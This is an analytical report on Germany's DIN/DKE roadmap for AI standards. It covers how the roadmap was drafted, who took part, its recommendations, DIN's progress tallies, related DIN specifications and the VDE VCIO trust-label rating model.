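# The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence by DIN and DKE

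## DIN, DKE and how the roadmap was made

The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence is a plan for the technical standards that Germany wants written for AI. Two standards bodies, DIN and DKE, drew it up for the federal economics ministry. They published a first edition in November 2020 and a second in December 2022. In each, they reviewed existing standards, identified gaps and recommended how to fill them. The roadmap is not binding, and carrying it out depends on companies, researchers and officials being willing to send people to the committees that write standards.

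### Two private bodies with a public task

DIN, the Deutsches Institut für Normung, was founded in 1917. It is a private non-profit association recognised by the federal government as the national standards body, and its standards cover subjects from acoustics and sports equipment to space flight. Its 599 staff organise meetings, edit texts and make sure the rules are followed, while more than 40,000 outside experts from business, science, government and civil society supply the content of the standards, DIN wrote in April 2025.

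The engineers' association VDE runs DKE, the German Commission for Electrical, Electronic and Information Technologies, which is also one of DIN's standards committees. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* (2019), a joint press release by DIN, DKE and the economics ministry, BMWi, DIN represents Germany in the international organisation ISO and the European committee CEN, and DKE does so in their electrotechnical counterparts, IEC and CENELEC. About 85 percent of DIN's projects now have an international background, so a German plan for AI standards is largely a plan for what Germans should propose abroad.

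In 2024 the DIN group earned 61.3 percent of its income itself, mainly by selling standards, other publications and services. Project funding from business brought in 17.4 percent, public project funding 11.9 percent and membership fees 9.4 percent. Experts or their employers also pay for committee seats. Under its current funding model, DIN charges 1,350 euros for one or two seats, rising to 16,200 euros for fifteen or more. Member companies with up to 2,000 employees get the first two seats free for one expert. Experts from the public sector and public research institutes pay nothing, nor do non-commercial consumers. Trade unions and advocacy groups are not on the list of exemptions.

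This model can leave funding gaps. In DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of its information technology committee, the managing director Andreas Lamm describes one so persistent that the committee considered giving up the secretariat of the European committee on cybersecurity. More money came after news of this reached a national strategy forum.

### Standards, specifications and certification

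German has two words, *Norm* and *Standard*, where English has only "standard". In this report, "standard" means *Norm*. The German *Standard* is broader and covers almost any agreed technical document. In its annual report, DIN distinguishes standards from specifications by procedure. A specification can come from any kind of consensus process, and the degree of consensus varies considerably. A standard needs a consensus that has passed through a public objection procedure, in which anyone may object to the draft within a set period, usually four months.

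Anyone can apply for a new DIN standard. A committee checks whether the industry needs it and drafts the text. DIN then puts the draft online for comment, and the committee works through the comments before publication. The experts involved must agree in principle on the final content, and they review each standard at least every five years. Committees are open to all in principle, but they normally have no more than 21 members. They decide their own composition and must keep the interested groups in balance.

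A DIN SPEC, DIN's own kind of specification, is quicker to produce than a standard. Anyone can start one, DIN announces the project, and a small group writes the text within a few months without having to reach consensus. DIN makes sure that the text does not conflict with existing standards and publishes it for free. It may later become the basis of a standard. Readers of a DIN SPEC cannot assume that rival firms or consumer groups had a chance to object.

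Following either kind of document is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Checking whether a product, system or organisation meets a document's requirements is called conformity assessment. A manufacturer can sometimes do this itself, but certification requires an independent body to do the check and confirm the result in writing.

The difficulty in certifying AI systems is testing them reliably. The first edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives an example from machine translation. Developers have long compared translation systems by their BLEU score, which measures how closely the output matches the word sequences of human translators. With an agreed score of this kind, regulators could leave the translation of private chats unregulated, require advance approval for systems that translate technical manuals, and forbid machine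 translation of courtroom testimony. But the score doesn't measure how serious an error is. A misplaced "not" can reverse the meaning of a text and barely change the score. In 2020, DIN and DKE wrote that reliable quality criteria and test procedures for AI systems were still lacking.

### The mandate of 2018

The roadmap originated in the AI Strategy that the federal government adopted on 15 November 2018. Under "Setting Standards", the tenth of the strategy's twelve fields of action, the government promised a joint project with DIN to "develop a roadmap on standards and specifications in the field of AI". It also suggested reviewing existing standards to see whether they suited AI.

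DIN and DKE had both commercial and ethical motives. In the first edition, they argued that countries that get their own standards adopted internationally have a head start, because their firms can build on solutions they already have. They named China and the United States as competitors well aware of this. They also wanted international standards to reflect European values, but held that society and politics decide what is ethical, while standards can help put those decisions into practice.

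Work on the roadmap began publicly on 16 October 2019, when DIN, DKE and the economics ministry brought some 300 people together at the ministry. Seven workshops that day covered the topics later assigned to seven working groups: foundations, ethics, quality and certification, IT security, industrial automation, mobility and logistics, and medicine. Drafting took seven months and more than 60 meetings, according to *Die Weichen stellen für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Elmas, 2021), a talk by the project's coordinator at DIN. The partners presented the roadmap at the government's Digital Summit on 30 November 2020, as the business administration association AWV reported in *Premiere der Normungsroadmap KI auf dem Digital-Gipfel 2020 der Bundesregierung* (2020).

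### The drafting procedure

A steering group of 20 people set the strategic direction of the first edition and was responsible for its content. Its chair was Wolfgang Wahlster, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The heads of the working groups led the drafting and reported to the steering group, and DIN coordinated the overall work.

The chapters follow a common pattern that shows how the groups identified gaps in standards. Each group first described the status quo in its field, including existing standards, and then set out what AI systems in that field require. It recorded a standardization need wherever existing standards fell short of those requirements. For the second edition, the groups relied more on concrete cases. The medicine group, for instance, worked through software that looks for tooth decay in X-ray images, an AI-based ventilation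 system for intensive care and a program that measures regions of the brain. The inventory of published standards, ongoing projects and committees fills about thirty pages of that edition.

The steering group met six times in 2020 and adopted the final recommendations by consensus in a closed meeting with the heads of the working groups. The recommendations in the second edition were adopted the same way. Each time, some thirty people settled the headline recommendations, although several hundred had contributed to the chapters. DIN and DKE describe an open invitation to take part, but no public objection period of the kind required for a standard. That seems reasonable for a non-binding plan, but it makes the composition of the top group more important than the total number of participants.

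After the roadmap was published, DIN had to turn the needs it listed into work for particular committees. Wahlster had said at the kick-off that the roadmap would order the gaps by urgency. In early 2021, DIN held six workshops, with about 500 registrations, and polled the participants on urgency. Its staff then worked out which standards committee each need belonged to, judged how precisely it was worded and discussed it with the committees' managing directors.

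In May 2021 the Coordination Group on AI Standardization and Conformity replaced the steering group. Elmas reported that the ministries for economics, research and labour gave it a mandate to carry out all the activities needed to implement the roadmap. It was also to help shape the European rules on AI and prepare the next edition. An expert group of 24 supports its members and links them to other initiatives. Because the coordination group steers the work of both identifying gaps and filling them, it has a reason to follow up on the gaps it identifies, but it also helps judge its own results.

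DIN and DKE began the second edition on 20 January 2022 with an online event that drew more than 600 people. By then the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, which relies on European standards for its technical detail, so the authors had to look for gaps with this law in mind. DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists nine working groups, all of which met online. Ethics moved into the group on basic topics, and new groups took on financial services, energy and the environment, and "sociotechnical systems", which covers how people and organisations work with AI. Robert Habeck, then economics minister, received the finished text at the Digital Summit on 9 December 2022, and more than 900 people followed the presentation of results on 26 January 2023, according to DIN's *Standardization Roadmap AI*.

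### Who took part

The number of experts who worked on the first edition is usually given as "around 300", but the foreword gives 185 authors and 88 other participants, 273 in total. For the second edition, DIN and DKE give a figure of more than 570. They sorted participants into eight categories, such as universities, trade unions and associations, and no category exceeded 30 percent in either edition. Large and small companies are counted as separate categories, so no single category shows the full share of business participants.

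Five of the 20 members of the steering group came from companies: Bosch, IBM, Microsoft, Siemens and the start-up neurocat. Another five represented business associations or chambers, including the association of the TÜV companies, which sell testing and certification and so have a direct interest in any certification programme for AI. The others were four researchers, three ministry officials, one member of the Bundestag, the head of DIN and one civil society representative, from the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. No trade union or consumer organisation had a seat.

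The coordination group was somewhat broader. In May 2021, its first members included three people listed under society and ethics, among them Detlef Gerst of the metalworkers' union IG Metall and Julia Kloiber of the non-profit Superrr Lab. By December 2022, only Gerst and Kloiber were left under that heading, while the group had seven people from business associations and chambers. Three of those seven worked for IBM, Bosch and Siemens Healthineers.

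Leadership of the working groups shifted from industry towards research between the first and second editions. In the first edition, six of the ten heads worked for companies. Microsoft and IBM, both American, together led the group on basic topics, although the project was meant to promote European values abroad. In the second edition, seven of the sixteen heads came from research institutes and universities, including four from the Fraunhofer institutes for applied research. Five came from companies, including Deutsche Bank for financial services. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) co-led the group on testing and certification in both editions.

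DIN also counts the AI experts it has since drawn into standards work. DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) gives 181 for the first edition by 5 February 2024, of whom 40 joined standards committees. Its *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) gives 346 for the second edition by 4 December 2024, of whom 85 joined committees. The rest went into looser formats such as DIN SPEC groups and user circles. The committee figures matter more because only active members of a German mirror committee, which forms the national position, can go on to represent Germany in the corresponding European or international body.

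DIN breaks both totals down by sector. If the numbers in its charts are in the same order as the labels, large corporations supplied the most recruits, with 71 of the 181 and 109 of the 346, while foundations, clubs and other non-profits supplied 13 and 19. On the same assumption, the number from smaller companies grew the most, from 14 to 59.

Civil society has a thin presence in standardization generally, not only in the roadmap. Civic Coding, a German network for AI in the public interest, complains in *Hemmnisse, Strategien und Forderungen* (2024) that civil society groups hardly use their opportunities to draft texts, comment on them or support organisations already taking part. A companion paper by Civic Coding (2024) attributes much of this to a lack of resources, which is plausible where the work is unpaid and a large company can send an employee. DIN's consumer council, the DIN-Verbraucherrat,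 had already acknowledged a need for more voices from civil society. During the final negotiations on the AI Act, the council set out to recruit a circle of AI experts to widen its expertise. Civic Coding recommends this circle as one of the easier ways to get involved, and adds that many groups do not know about such options.

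## What the two editions recommend and how much has been carried out

The first edition covers seven topics. Four concern AI in general: basic topics, ethics, certification and IT security. DIN and DKE considered the other three (industrial automation, mobility and medicine) especially important for Germany. They found more than 70 standardization needs across the seven topics and added five overarching recommendations.

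### The five recommendations of 2020

One recommendation was to standardize data reference models, which are agreed descriptions of the data that systems exchange and what each item means. Without them, different companies' AI systems in a supply chain cannot work together automatically. For example, a supplier's system might forecast late deliveries and a carmaker's system might replan production around them. If the supplier records the dispatch date as "delivery date" and the carmaker reads it as the arrival date, the plan will be wrong even though neither system has malfunctioned.

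On security, DIN and DKE reasoned that AI systems are essentially IT systems, for which many standards already exist. They proposed an "umbrella standard" that would combine those standards and test procedures and add whatever is specific to AI. For example, an attacker can corrupt the data from which an AI system learns, which tests for conventional software don't cover. More detailed standards could then come under the umbrella standard.

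The most ambitious proposal was a national programme called "Trusted AI". Its participants would develop reproducible tests for properties such as reliability, robustness and functional safety. Standards would set requirements for these properties, and certifiers would check systems against them. The tests had to be developed first, and Wahlster and DIN's chairman, Christoph Winterhalter, conceded in their foreword that much of the necessary research was still to be done. DIN and DKE still saw a chance for Germany to build the world's first certification programme of this kind.

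On use cases, DIN and DKE recommended that committees start from applications ready for industrial use, work out which standards these require, and test the resulting standards on the same applications. AI changes quickly, so committees that try to predict what industry will need may get it wrong.

### How the criticality check would sort systems

The remaining recommendation, an initial criticality check, was meant to spare harmless AI unnecessary bureaucracy. DIN and DKE worried about self-learning systems that make decisions about people, their possessions or their access to scarce resources, because unplanned problems in such systems can endanger fundamental rights or democratic values. Much AI does not pose this risk. The check would quickly determine, on a sound legal basis, whether a system could conflict with those rights or values. If it couldn't, its developers could proceed freely.

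For example, a system that ranks applicants for subsidised flats and adjusts its ranking as it learns which tenants pay on time would need closer examination, because it is self-learning and decides which people get scarce housing. Developers of a system that learns to find scratches in sheet metal would finish the check in minutes, because the system makes no decisions about people or scarce goods.

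A system that predicts when a machine will break down is harder to classify. It seems as harmless as the scratch detector, but a factory could use its predictions to decide which operators are wearing out their machines. The classification depends on how a company uses the system, so someone would have to repeat the check whenever the use changes. The wording, read literally, also leaves a gap, because a fixed formula that refuses loans is not self-learning and would pass even though it can still deny customers loans.

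A yes-or-no check also doesn't show how serious a possible conflict is. German experts later took up this question. By May 2023, the joint AI committee of DIN and DKE had one ad hoc group on a criticality matrix and another on the roadmap's recommendations, according to *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene* (Höhndorf, 2023), a talk by the committee's deputy chair.

### What changed in the second edition

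The draft AI Act, published after the first edition, sorted AI systems by risk. In a greeting to the second edition, Habeck explained that the Act would set requirements for transparency, accuracy, IT security and human oversight, depending on a system's risk level. DIN and DKE also discussed the draft in their introduction, including its risk classes and the role of harmonised standards, which European committees write at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

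The second edition's main recommendations do not include the criticality check, most likely because the draft Act already sorted AI systems by risk. Certification moved from fourth place on the list to first. In 2020 it was mainly meant to win customers' trust and a lead in world markets. With the Act on its way, manufacturers would also need agreed methods of showing that they complied with the law.

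Other changes had less to do with the EU. Use cases were no longer on the list of recommendations, but the working groups were by now using them as a method. The security standard was also removed from the list, although security remained a topic. In their foreword, Wahlster and Winterhalter cited rising energy costs, disrupted supply chains and the war in Ukraine, and presented industrial AI as a partial remedy, for instance in cutting factories' energy consumption. That helps to explain why energy and environment became one of the nine topics. The other eight were basic topics, security and safety, testing and certification, sociotechnical systems, industrial automation, mobility, medicine and financial services.

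### The six recommendations of 2022

DIN and DKE now counted 116 standardization needs and made six main recommendations. They asked for a "horizontal" programme of conformity assessment and certification, meaning one that works across all sectors, and wanted to validate it before standardizing it. In the chapter on testing and certification, they called for reliable quality criteria and reproducible test methods. Without reproducible methods, two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same system, and manufacturers would take their products to the more lenient one.

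The recommendation on data calls for shared infrastructures and data quality standards for both developing and validating AI systems. Validation matters because a developer who tests a system on data with the same flaws as the training data will get a good result but learn little from it. In the foreword, Wahlster and Winterhalter also demanded easier access to data, which they thought Germany was in danger of blocking. Quality standards can't settle that dispute, because labelling patient records well doesn't make them any less private.

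DIN and DKE also recommended treating humans as part of the system at every stage of its life cycle. This recommendation reflects the work on sociotechnical systems, which covered the design of humane work, the interaction between people and technology, and the changes a company must make to its structures and processes. They considered these changes particularly difficult for small and medium-sized firms. A standard of this kind would cover problems that a test of the software alone misses. For example, a worker who has four seconds to overrule a machine's decision cannot usefully oversee it, however accurate the machine is.

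For medicine, the roadmap recommends specifications for assessing systems that learn continually or in increments. Conformity assessment normally examines a product at one point in time, but a diagnostic system that keeps learning from new patients may behave differently a year later, so the original test results may no longer apply. Forbidding all learning after approval would avoid this problem but give up a possible benefit. A specification would therefore have to state which changes a manufacturer may make without a new assessment and which tests must be repeated after each change.

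For mobility, the roadmap recommends developing secure and trusted applications through best practices and assurance (assembling evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use). The last recommendation is for overarching data standards and dynamic modelling techniques, so that AI systems can be designed efficiently and sustainably. A fixed estimate of an AI system's energy use soon goes out of date, because consumption depends on how often the system is used and retrained.

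None of the six recommendations deals specifically with foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days before Habeck received the roadmap. By April 2024, DIN had set up a user circle for foundation models.

### DIN's tallies

DIN has published several counts of how much of the two editions has been carried out. It sorts the items by who would have to act on them, with separate categories for the main recommendations and for the remaining items, which it calls "notes". The table gives the February 2024 count for the first edition and the April and December 2024 counts for the second.

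| Category | First edition, February 2024 | Second edition, April 2024 | Second edition, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | 46 | 85 | 88 |
| Research | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Lawmakers | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Main recommendations | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Notes | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 83 | 122 | 122 |

The totals include the main recommendations, so the second edition's 122 items are its 116 needs plus six main recommendations. DIN and DKE called all the needs "standardization needs", but standards committees could not meet all of them. Excluding the main recommendations, standards bodies were responsible for 59 percent of the items in the first edition and 76 percent in the second, which made the second edition more of a work programme for committees.

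Some of the changes in the figures come from DIN moving items between categories, not from progress on the items. Between April and July 2024, the number of research items fell from 18 to 14, while the number for standards bodies rose from 85 to 89. By DIN's October count, the number for standards bodies had fallen by one and the number of notes had risen by one.

The charts give only an upper limit on how many items were complete. In February 2024, more than three years after the first edition appeared, no status accounted for more than 41 percent of its 46 items for standards bodies, so at most 19 were complete. DIN had carried at least one of the unfinished items over into the second edition. In December 2024, two years after the second edition was published, no status accounted for more than 35 percent of its 88 items, so at most 31 were complete. Most of the programme was still unfinished,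 but that is not necessarily slow, since standards often take years.

The charts do not reliably show progress from April to December 2024, because DIN changed the status categories in July. In April, it used four: done, in progress, in preparation and not yet dealt with. In July, it added "partly carried out" and "will not be carried out", so an item whose status changed may only have received a more exact label. The new categories are still an improvement, because they show that DIN had given up on some needs, at least two of the 88 by December.

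There is no completion chart for the items addressed to lawmakers. For the nine in the second edition, DIN cites a position paper and exchanges with political actors in Germany and Europe. A standards body can do little more than that, but these activities don't show whether a legislature acted.

### What counts as carrying out a recommendation

According to DIN's *Implementation of Results (Roadmap 2nd edition)* (2023), the central aim at the start was to adapt or supplement existing standards and to develop new ones. To tally progress, however, DIN matches each main recommendation to committees, projects and documents that it regards as relevant, and some of these are only loosely related to the recommendation.

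DIN assigns two of the five 2020 recommendations to committees without naming a document. Data reference models go to the joint AI committee, and the umbrella standard for security goes to the committee on IT security techniques. For "Trusted AI", DIN names a German research project on certification. It matches the criticality check to ISO/IEC 42005, a draft international standard on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society. The two are related, but a full impact assessment takes much more work than a quick check to screen out harmless systems. For the use cases, DIN names a technical report that the international committee SC 42 was already compiling when the roadmap came out.

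This last match shows the method's main weakness, which is that a project can fit a recommendation without having resulted from it. Under safe mobility, DIN lists a VDE application rule from June 2021, eighteen months before the second edition made the recommendation. In April 2024, DIN matched the recommendation on sustainable AI to three standards on life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. Two of the standards date from 2006, and none is about AI. By December, DIN had replaced this list with nine entries, including a draft report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, which fits much better.

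The number of entries listed beside the six recommendations rose from 19 in April to 34 in December. All of the growth was in medicine, mobility and sustainability, and some of it is double counting. DIN lists ISO/IEC 42006, a draft standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, under three recommendations. Under mobility, it lists one European project twice, by its European number and by its German one. Not every entry closely matches its recommendation. One addition under medicine is a draft standard on annotating and processing data for AI in dentistry. It could be useful for software that detects tooth decay, but it does not address how to assess a system that keeps learning.

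The recommendation to treat humans as part of the system made the least visible progress. In April 2024, DIN's list of measures named only a committee on ergonomics. From July through its December count, DIN listed the matter as under discussion in that committee. Two years after publication, DIN had reported no project for this recommendation, which is the one that most directly concerns workers.

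Some of the other needs were too vague for a committee to act on. In April 2024, DIN had three ad hoc groups to make needs more concrete. One dealt with AI-specific attacks and protective measures, another with model validation and risk assessment, and the third with IT security. Only the group on model validation was still listed in July.

The list of newly founded bodies is better evidence of the roadmap's effect, although DIN says only that these bodies deal with the roadmap's needs "among other things". By December 2024, the list included four committees or coordinating bodies, including one for AI in medicine and healthcare, and 13 specification projects, up from seven in April. Most have an obvious connection to AI, but one concerns the digital reporting of surplus food in supply chains, which suggests that DIN was not very strict about what it listed.

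Many of the matches are international projects, as one would expect, since DIN's information technology committee gives international work the highest priority and supports European projects where there is a specifically European need. The roadmap has succeeded if German experts get their ideas into an ISO standard, whoever started the project. To show this, DIN would have to report what those experts proposed and how much of it the final text contains, which the tallies do not include. A standard listed as "in progress" may also be far from publication, as the delays to the AI Act standards show.

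### Since the last count

DIN's December 2024 count appears to be its latest, and there is no sign of a third edition. *Normen und Standards*, a DIN lobbying paper from about late 2025, mentions two AI roadmaps. It calls on the government to continue funding AI standardization and to give companies, especially small firms and start-ups, more support for taking part. It also calls for spending on standards work to count as research and development costs eligible for funding.

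In May 2026, the federal research ministry published the government's own AI roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*, which includes a measure to identify and support strategic AI standardization. The measure is one sentence long and has no budget or deadline, and all federal measures in the document depend on available funds. None of the milestones is itself a standard, but the document names standardization as a partner for two of them: building data ecosystems by 2030 and developing three AI systems for particular fields by 2029.

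Elsewhere in the document, the government calls for a stronger German presence in ISO/IEC and CEN/CENELEC and promises to keep supporting work on the AI Act standards, but it does not mention DIN and DKE's roadmap. It notes that formal requests for standards on sustainable AI and on general-purpose AI models are still outstanding. DIN and DKE had made sustainable AI one of their six main recommendations almost three and a half years earlier.

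## German specifications, AI testing and the VDE trust label

Most of the new groups that DIN counts towards the roadmap write specifications rather than standards. Under DIN's rules (DIN, 2024), anyone who wants to start a DIN SPEC sends a written request, and DIN staff check whether existing or planned documents already cover the subject. They then publish a business plan, and for four weeks anyone may comment on it or ask to join. In August 2025, for example, DIN (2025) invited comments on a plan for a test of the energy efficiency of AI applications, a subject close to the roadmap's recommendation on sustainable AI.

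The participants who adopt the business plan at the first meeting form the consortium. They must come from at least three organisations, which can all represent the same interest. Each organisation has one vote, and a simple majority decides. Members share the costs equally, which can deter groups with little money. They also decide whether to let others join later. They don't have to publish a draft. If they do, the public has two months to comment, but the consortium alone decides what to do with the comments. The foreword names only the members who voted for the text, so readers cannot see who opposed it.

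A DIN SPEC is quick to produce, but the faster process gives weaker protection against one-sided texts. For example, three makers of hiring software could adopt, by two votes to one, a fairness test that their own products pass. DIN limits the damage by keeping each edition of a DIN SPEC valid for at most six years. If DIN publishes a standard on the same subject, the consortium must remove any contradictions or DIN withdraws the specification.

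### The DIN SPEC 92001 series

DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first part of the series, appeared six months before work on the roadmap publicly began. The start-up neurocat, which later had a seat on the roadmap's steering group, initiated this first part. According to DIN's *Ensuring AI quality*, the consortium finished in eight months. Its members included Bosch, Microsoft, TÜV Süd, several universities and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, but no trade union or consumer organisation.

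Part 1 is a "quality metamodel", a framework for the quality of an AI module, meaning the part of a software system that uses AI. Its three pillars are functionality and performance, robustness, and comprehensibility. DIN also lists the module's environment, platform, data and model as things to examine, since a fault can start in any of them. According to StandICT.eu's *DIN SPEC 92001-1*, the framework links quality to the module's life cycle, drawing on the international software standard ISO/IEC 12207. Bias, for instance, mainly concerns the concept and development phases, when developers choose the data.

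A developer first classifies the module as high-risk or low-risk. It is high-risk if its use affects safety, security, privacy or ethics. DIN's *KI-Qualität sichern* explains that developers of high-risk modules may not deviate from the defined quality requirements, or must justify any deviation. (The brochure's English version omits the "not" and so appears to permit deviations.) The recommendations for low-risk modules are less strict.

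Suppose a pharmacy wants software that reads handwritten prescriptions. The module is high-risk because a misread dose could injure a patient. Its developers would have to consider the lighting in the pharmacy, the scanner, the handwriting samples and the model itself, and record a reason for any permitted deviation. The risk level is easy to misjudge because it depends on how the software is used, as in the roadmap's criticality check. DIN gives the automatic classification of text and images as an example of harmless AI, but software that looks for tooth decay in X-rays also classifies images.

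DIN had announced part 2 as "Quality Requirements", but the published part covers only robustness. DIN's *Robust AI* describes a procedure in which an organisation first sets general requirements for the AI risks it faces, then analyses the threats and their impact, and evaluates the system's robustness. For the prescription reader, the threats might include smudged ink and deliberately altered characters. The developers would work out what harm a wrong reading could do, then measure how often smudges and alterations cause one. They would need to keep the risk class, threat analysis and test results on file for anyone else to check their conclusions.

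The third part, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers explainability in 24 pages. An explanation may concern a single result, such as why the software read "50" instead of "5", or the whole model's behaviour. DIN's catalogue still lists part 1 as current, more than six years after its publication in April 2019.

### Newer specifications

DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), DIN/TS 92004, covers how to identify and analyse risks throughout an AI system's life. It is a prestandard. According to the occupational safety body KAN (2009), a standards committee writes prestandards under the same basic principles as standards. A chart from the industry association Bitkom (2023) places the work in the joint AI committee of DIN and DKE, so the document has a broader base than a consortium's text.

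DIN SPEC 92005 covers how to measure uncertainty in machine learning. A system that reports 90 percent confidence, for example, should be right about nine times in ten. The specification was out by December 2024, when DIN listed two related projects only as business plans. DIN SPEC 92006 would set requirements for AI testing tools, because a faulty tool can approve a faulty system. DIN SPEC 91512-1 would address the fairness of AI in the financial sector.

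### From research projects to certificates

None of these specifications creates the certification programme that the roadmap called for. DIN matched "Trusted AI" to the research project Zertifizierte KI ("certified AI"), in which it was a partner. It also listed the project, along with safe.trAIn, KI Absicherung and two others, as meant to meet the first edition's research needs. Such a project can develop test methods, but manufacturers can apply for a certificate only after someone turns those methods into fixed requirements and certifiers adopt them. DIN's February 2024 count includes the project but no certification scheme resulting from it.

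DIN lists a project called AICRIS and the international standard ISO/IEC 42006 under the second edition's certification recommendation. It also lists AICRIS under medicine and mobility. The three AICRIS entries are weak evidence of progress, because DIN attributes no document, test method or certificate to the project.

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. A management system consists of the responsibilities, procedures and checks through which an organisation manages its AI. Certifiers already issue certificates to companies under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which defines the management system itself.

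Such a certificate covers the organisation, not its products. It confirms that a bank, for example, has procedures for finding and handling problems with its credit model, but the model may still make poor predictions. The roadmap asked for reproducible tests of the AI systems themselves, which ISO/IEC 42006 does not provide.

### From a value to a rating

VDE's label grades products instead of passing or failing them. The idea came from the AI Ethics Impact Group, which VDE led with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation. By 2020 there were well over a hundred AI ethics guidelines, and nearly all named similar values, such as privacy and fairness. But they gave developers little help in applying those values and gave inspectors little to check.

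The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposes to close this gap with the VCIO model, named after its four levels. The model breaks each value down into criteria, which define when a system fulfils it. Indicators are questions that show whether the system meets a criterion, and observables are the possible answers. The group wanted to display the results like an energy efficiency label, with a letter grade for each of six values.

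VDE published a detailed version, VDE SPEC 90012, in April 2022. Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum initiated it, and experts from BASF, SAP, Siemens, TÜV Süd and several universities took part. The specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Peylo, Slama et al., 2022), uses five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Environmental sustainability, the sixth value in 2020, is now a criterion under fairness, so a developer whose data centres run on less than 20 percent renewable energy loses points for fairness.

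An imaginary app that corrects its users' pronunciation of a foreign language would receive a privacy rating based on three criteria. Each indicator receives a letter from A (best) to G (worst). In the calculation, A counts as 0 points and G as 6.

| Criterion | Indicator | Observable | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Does the organisation comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law? | Yes | A (0) |
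| Protection of personal data | How anonymous are the data? | Codes replace users' names | D (3) |
| Protection of personal data | Can anyone extract personal data from the system? | Only with great effort | C (2) |
| Protection of personal data | What protects the system against such attacks? | Risk analysis, countermeasures, access control and penetration tests | B (1) |
| Consent and information | Do users see a privacy impact assessment when they consent? | Yes, a general one | C (2) |
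| Consent and information | Has anyone examined the consent process for manipulative design? | No | G (6) |

The app collects data only from its users, so the assessor skips two further indicators about other people. Data processing scores 0, which is an A. The three scores for protection average 2, which is a C, and the two for consent average 4, which is an E. The three criteria average 2, so the app gets a C for privacy.

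### Averages or minimum requirements

The AI Ethics Impact Group had advised against averages, which it compared to school grades, where a B in one test makes up for a D in another. It preferred the method used for water quality, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is. The group regarded every indicator as necessary. It argued that developers who check for bias but do nothing about what they find might as well not have checked. It conceded that minimum requirements give a manufacturer little reason to improve a single indicator beyond the required level, and suggested adding a plus sign to the letter rating as a reward.

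Averaging can hide serious failings. Suppose the company behind another language app violates the GDPR but gets an A on the other two privacy criteria. Its scores of 6, 0 and 0 also average 2, so the app receives the same C as the first one. A customer comparing the two labels could not tell that one company was breaking the law.

Peylo and colleagues provide for "negative anchors", indicators that reduce a whole criterion to G if the system fails them completely. These would not change the result here, because anchors do not apply when criteria are combined into a value. The tables in the specification also do not mark any indicator as a negative anchor. The rules are stricter for systems with several parts. If an AI system uses three data sets, for example, the worst-documented one determines the documentation rating.

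### How the label differs from a certificate

Hallensleben (2023), who worked on the model at VDE, distinguishes the standard, which supplies the metric, from the label, which communicates the result. Neither includes a minimum level, which Peylo and colleagues leave to companies, users or governments to set. A product rated G for transparency could therefore carry the label, whereas a certifier would refuse to certify a product that missed a required level.

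The 2020 report included a separate tool for deciding which level is enough. It sorts uses of AI into five classes by how much harm they could do and how much the people affected depend on the decision. Class 0 needs no rating, and class 4 covers uses that regulators should prohibit, such as autonomous weapons. For class 2, a regulator might require at least a B for every value. Software that predicts reoffending would thus get the same ratings whether a court used it to decide on parole or a social worker used it to plan support after prison, but the required ratings could differ.

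It is still undecided who should assign the ratings. The AI Ethics Impact Group suggested, as an initial hypothesis, that independent assessors should check ratings from A to D and that manufacturers could declare E to G themselves. This makes sense because few firms would falsely claim a bad grade. VDE SPEC 90012 does not include this rule or assign the job to anyone. Unless the label identifies who did the rating, buyers cannot tell whether a C came from a test laboratory or from the manufacturer.

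The label does not prove compliance with the AI Act either. A VDE SPEC is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. Peylo and colleagues designed their specification to fit the draft Act and hoped that a rating could both demonstrate compliance and set products apart in the market. In a talk later that year, Peylo (2022) described work on turning the label into a European standard. The averages would be a problem even then, because a manufacturer cannot make up for missing one legal requirement by exceeding another.

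### Use of the model

In October 2022, VDE and the French research consortium Confiance.ai agreed to create a joint label by 2023. VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) lists Airbus, Renault, Thales, Siemens and Bosch among the companies involved. Hallensleben, then VDE's head of digitalisation and AI, predicted that only products with the label would ultimately succeed, even worldwide, but that has not happened. VDE's current overview of its work on trustworthy AI presents the specification but mentions neither the AI Trust Label nor a Franco-German one. It names companies that helped write the specification, but no product rated under it.

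MISSION KI, a federal initiative, uses the VCIO model. In November 2025, its partners presented a voluntary quality standard for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). VDE developed the standard with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and a Fraunhofer institute. A company describes its use case and analyses what could go wrong, then rates its system with a VCIO catalogue and documents the evidence. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* classes this as a self-assessment and lists six quality dimensions, including human oversight and AI-specific cybersecurity. The software that guides companies through the assessment is open source.

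The evaluation produces a report rather than a certificate. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the help VDE sells with the process, from a first workshop to the final documentation. A company that wants outside confirmation can use AIQ, which audits AI systems and awards a quality seal. VDE's description of the seal does not name the standard applied or the minimum level required, so buyers would have to ask what the audit covered.

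### Can a scale measure ethics?

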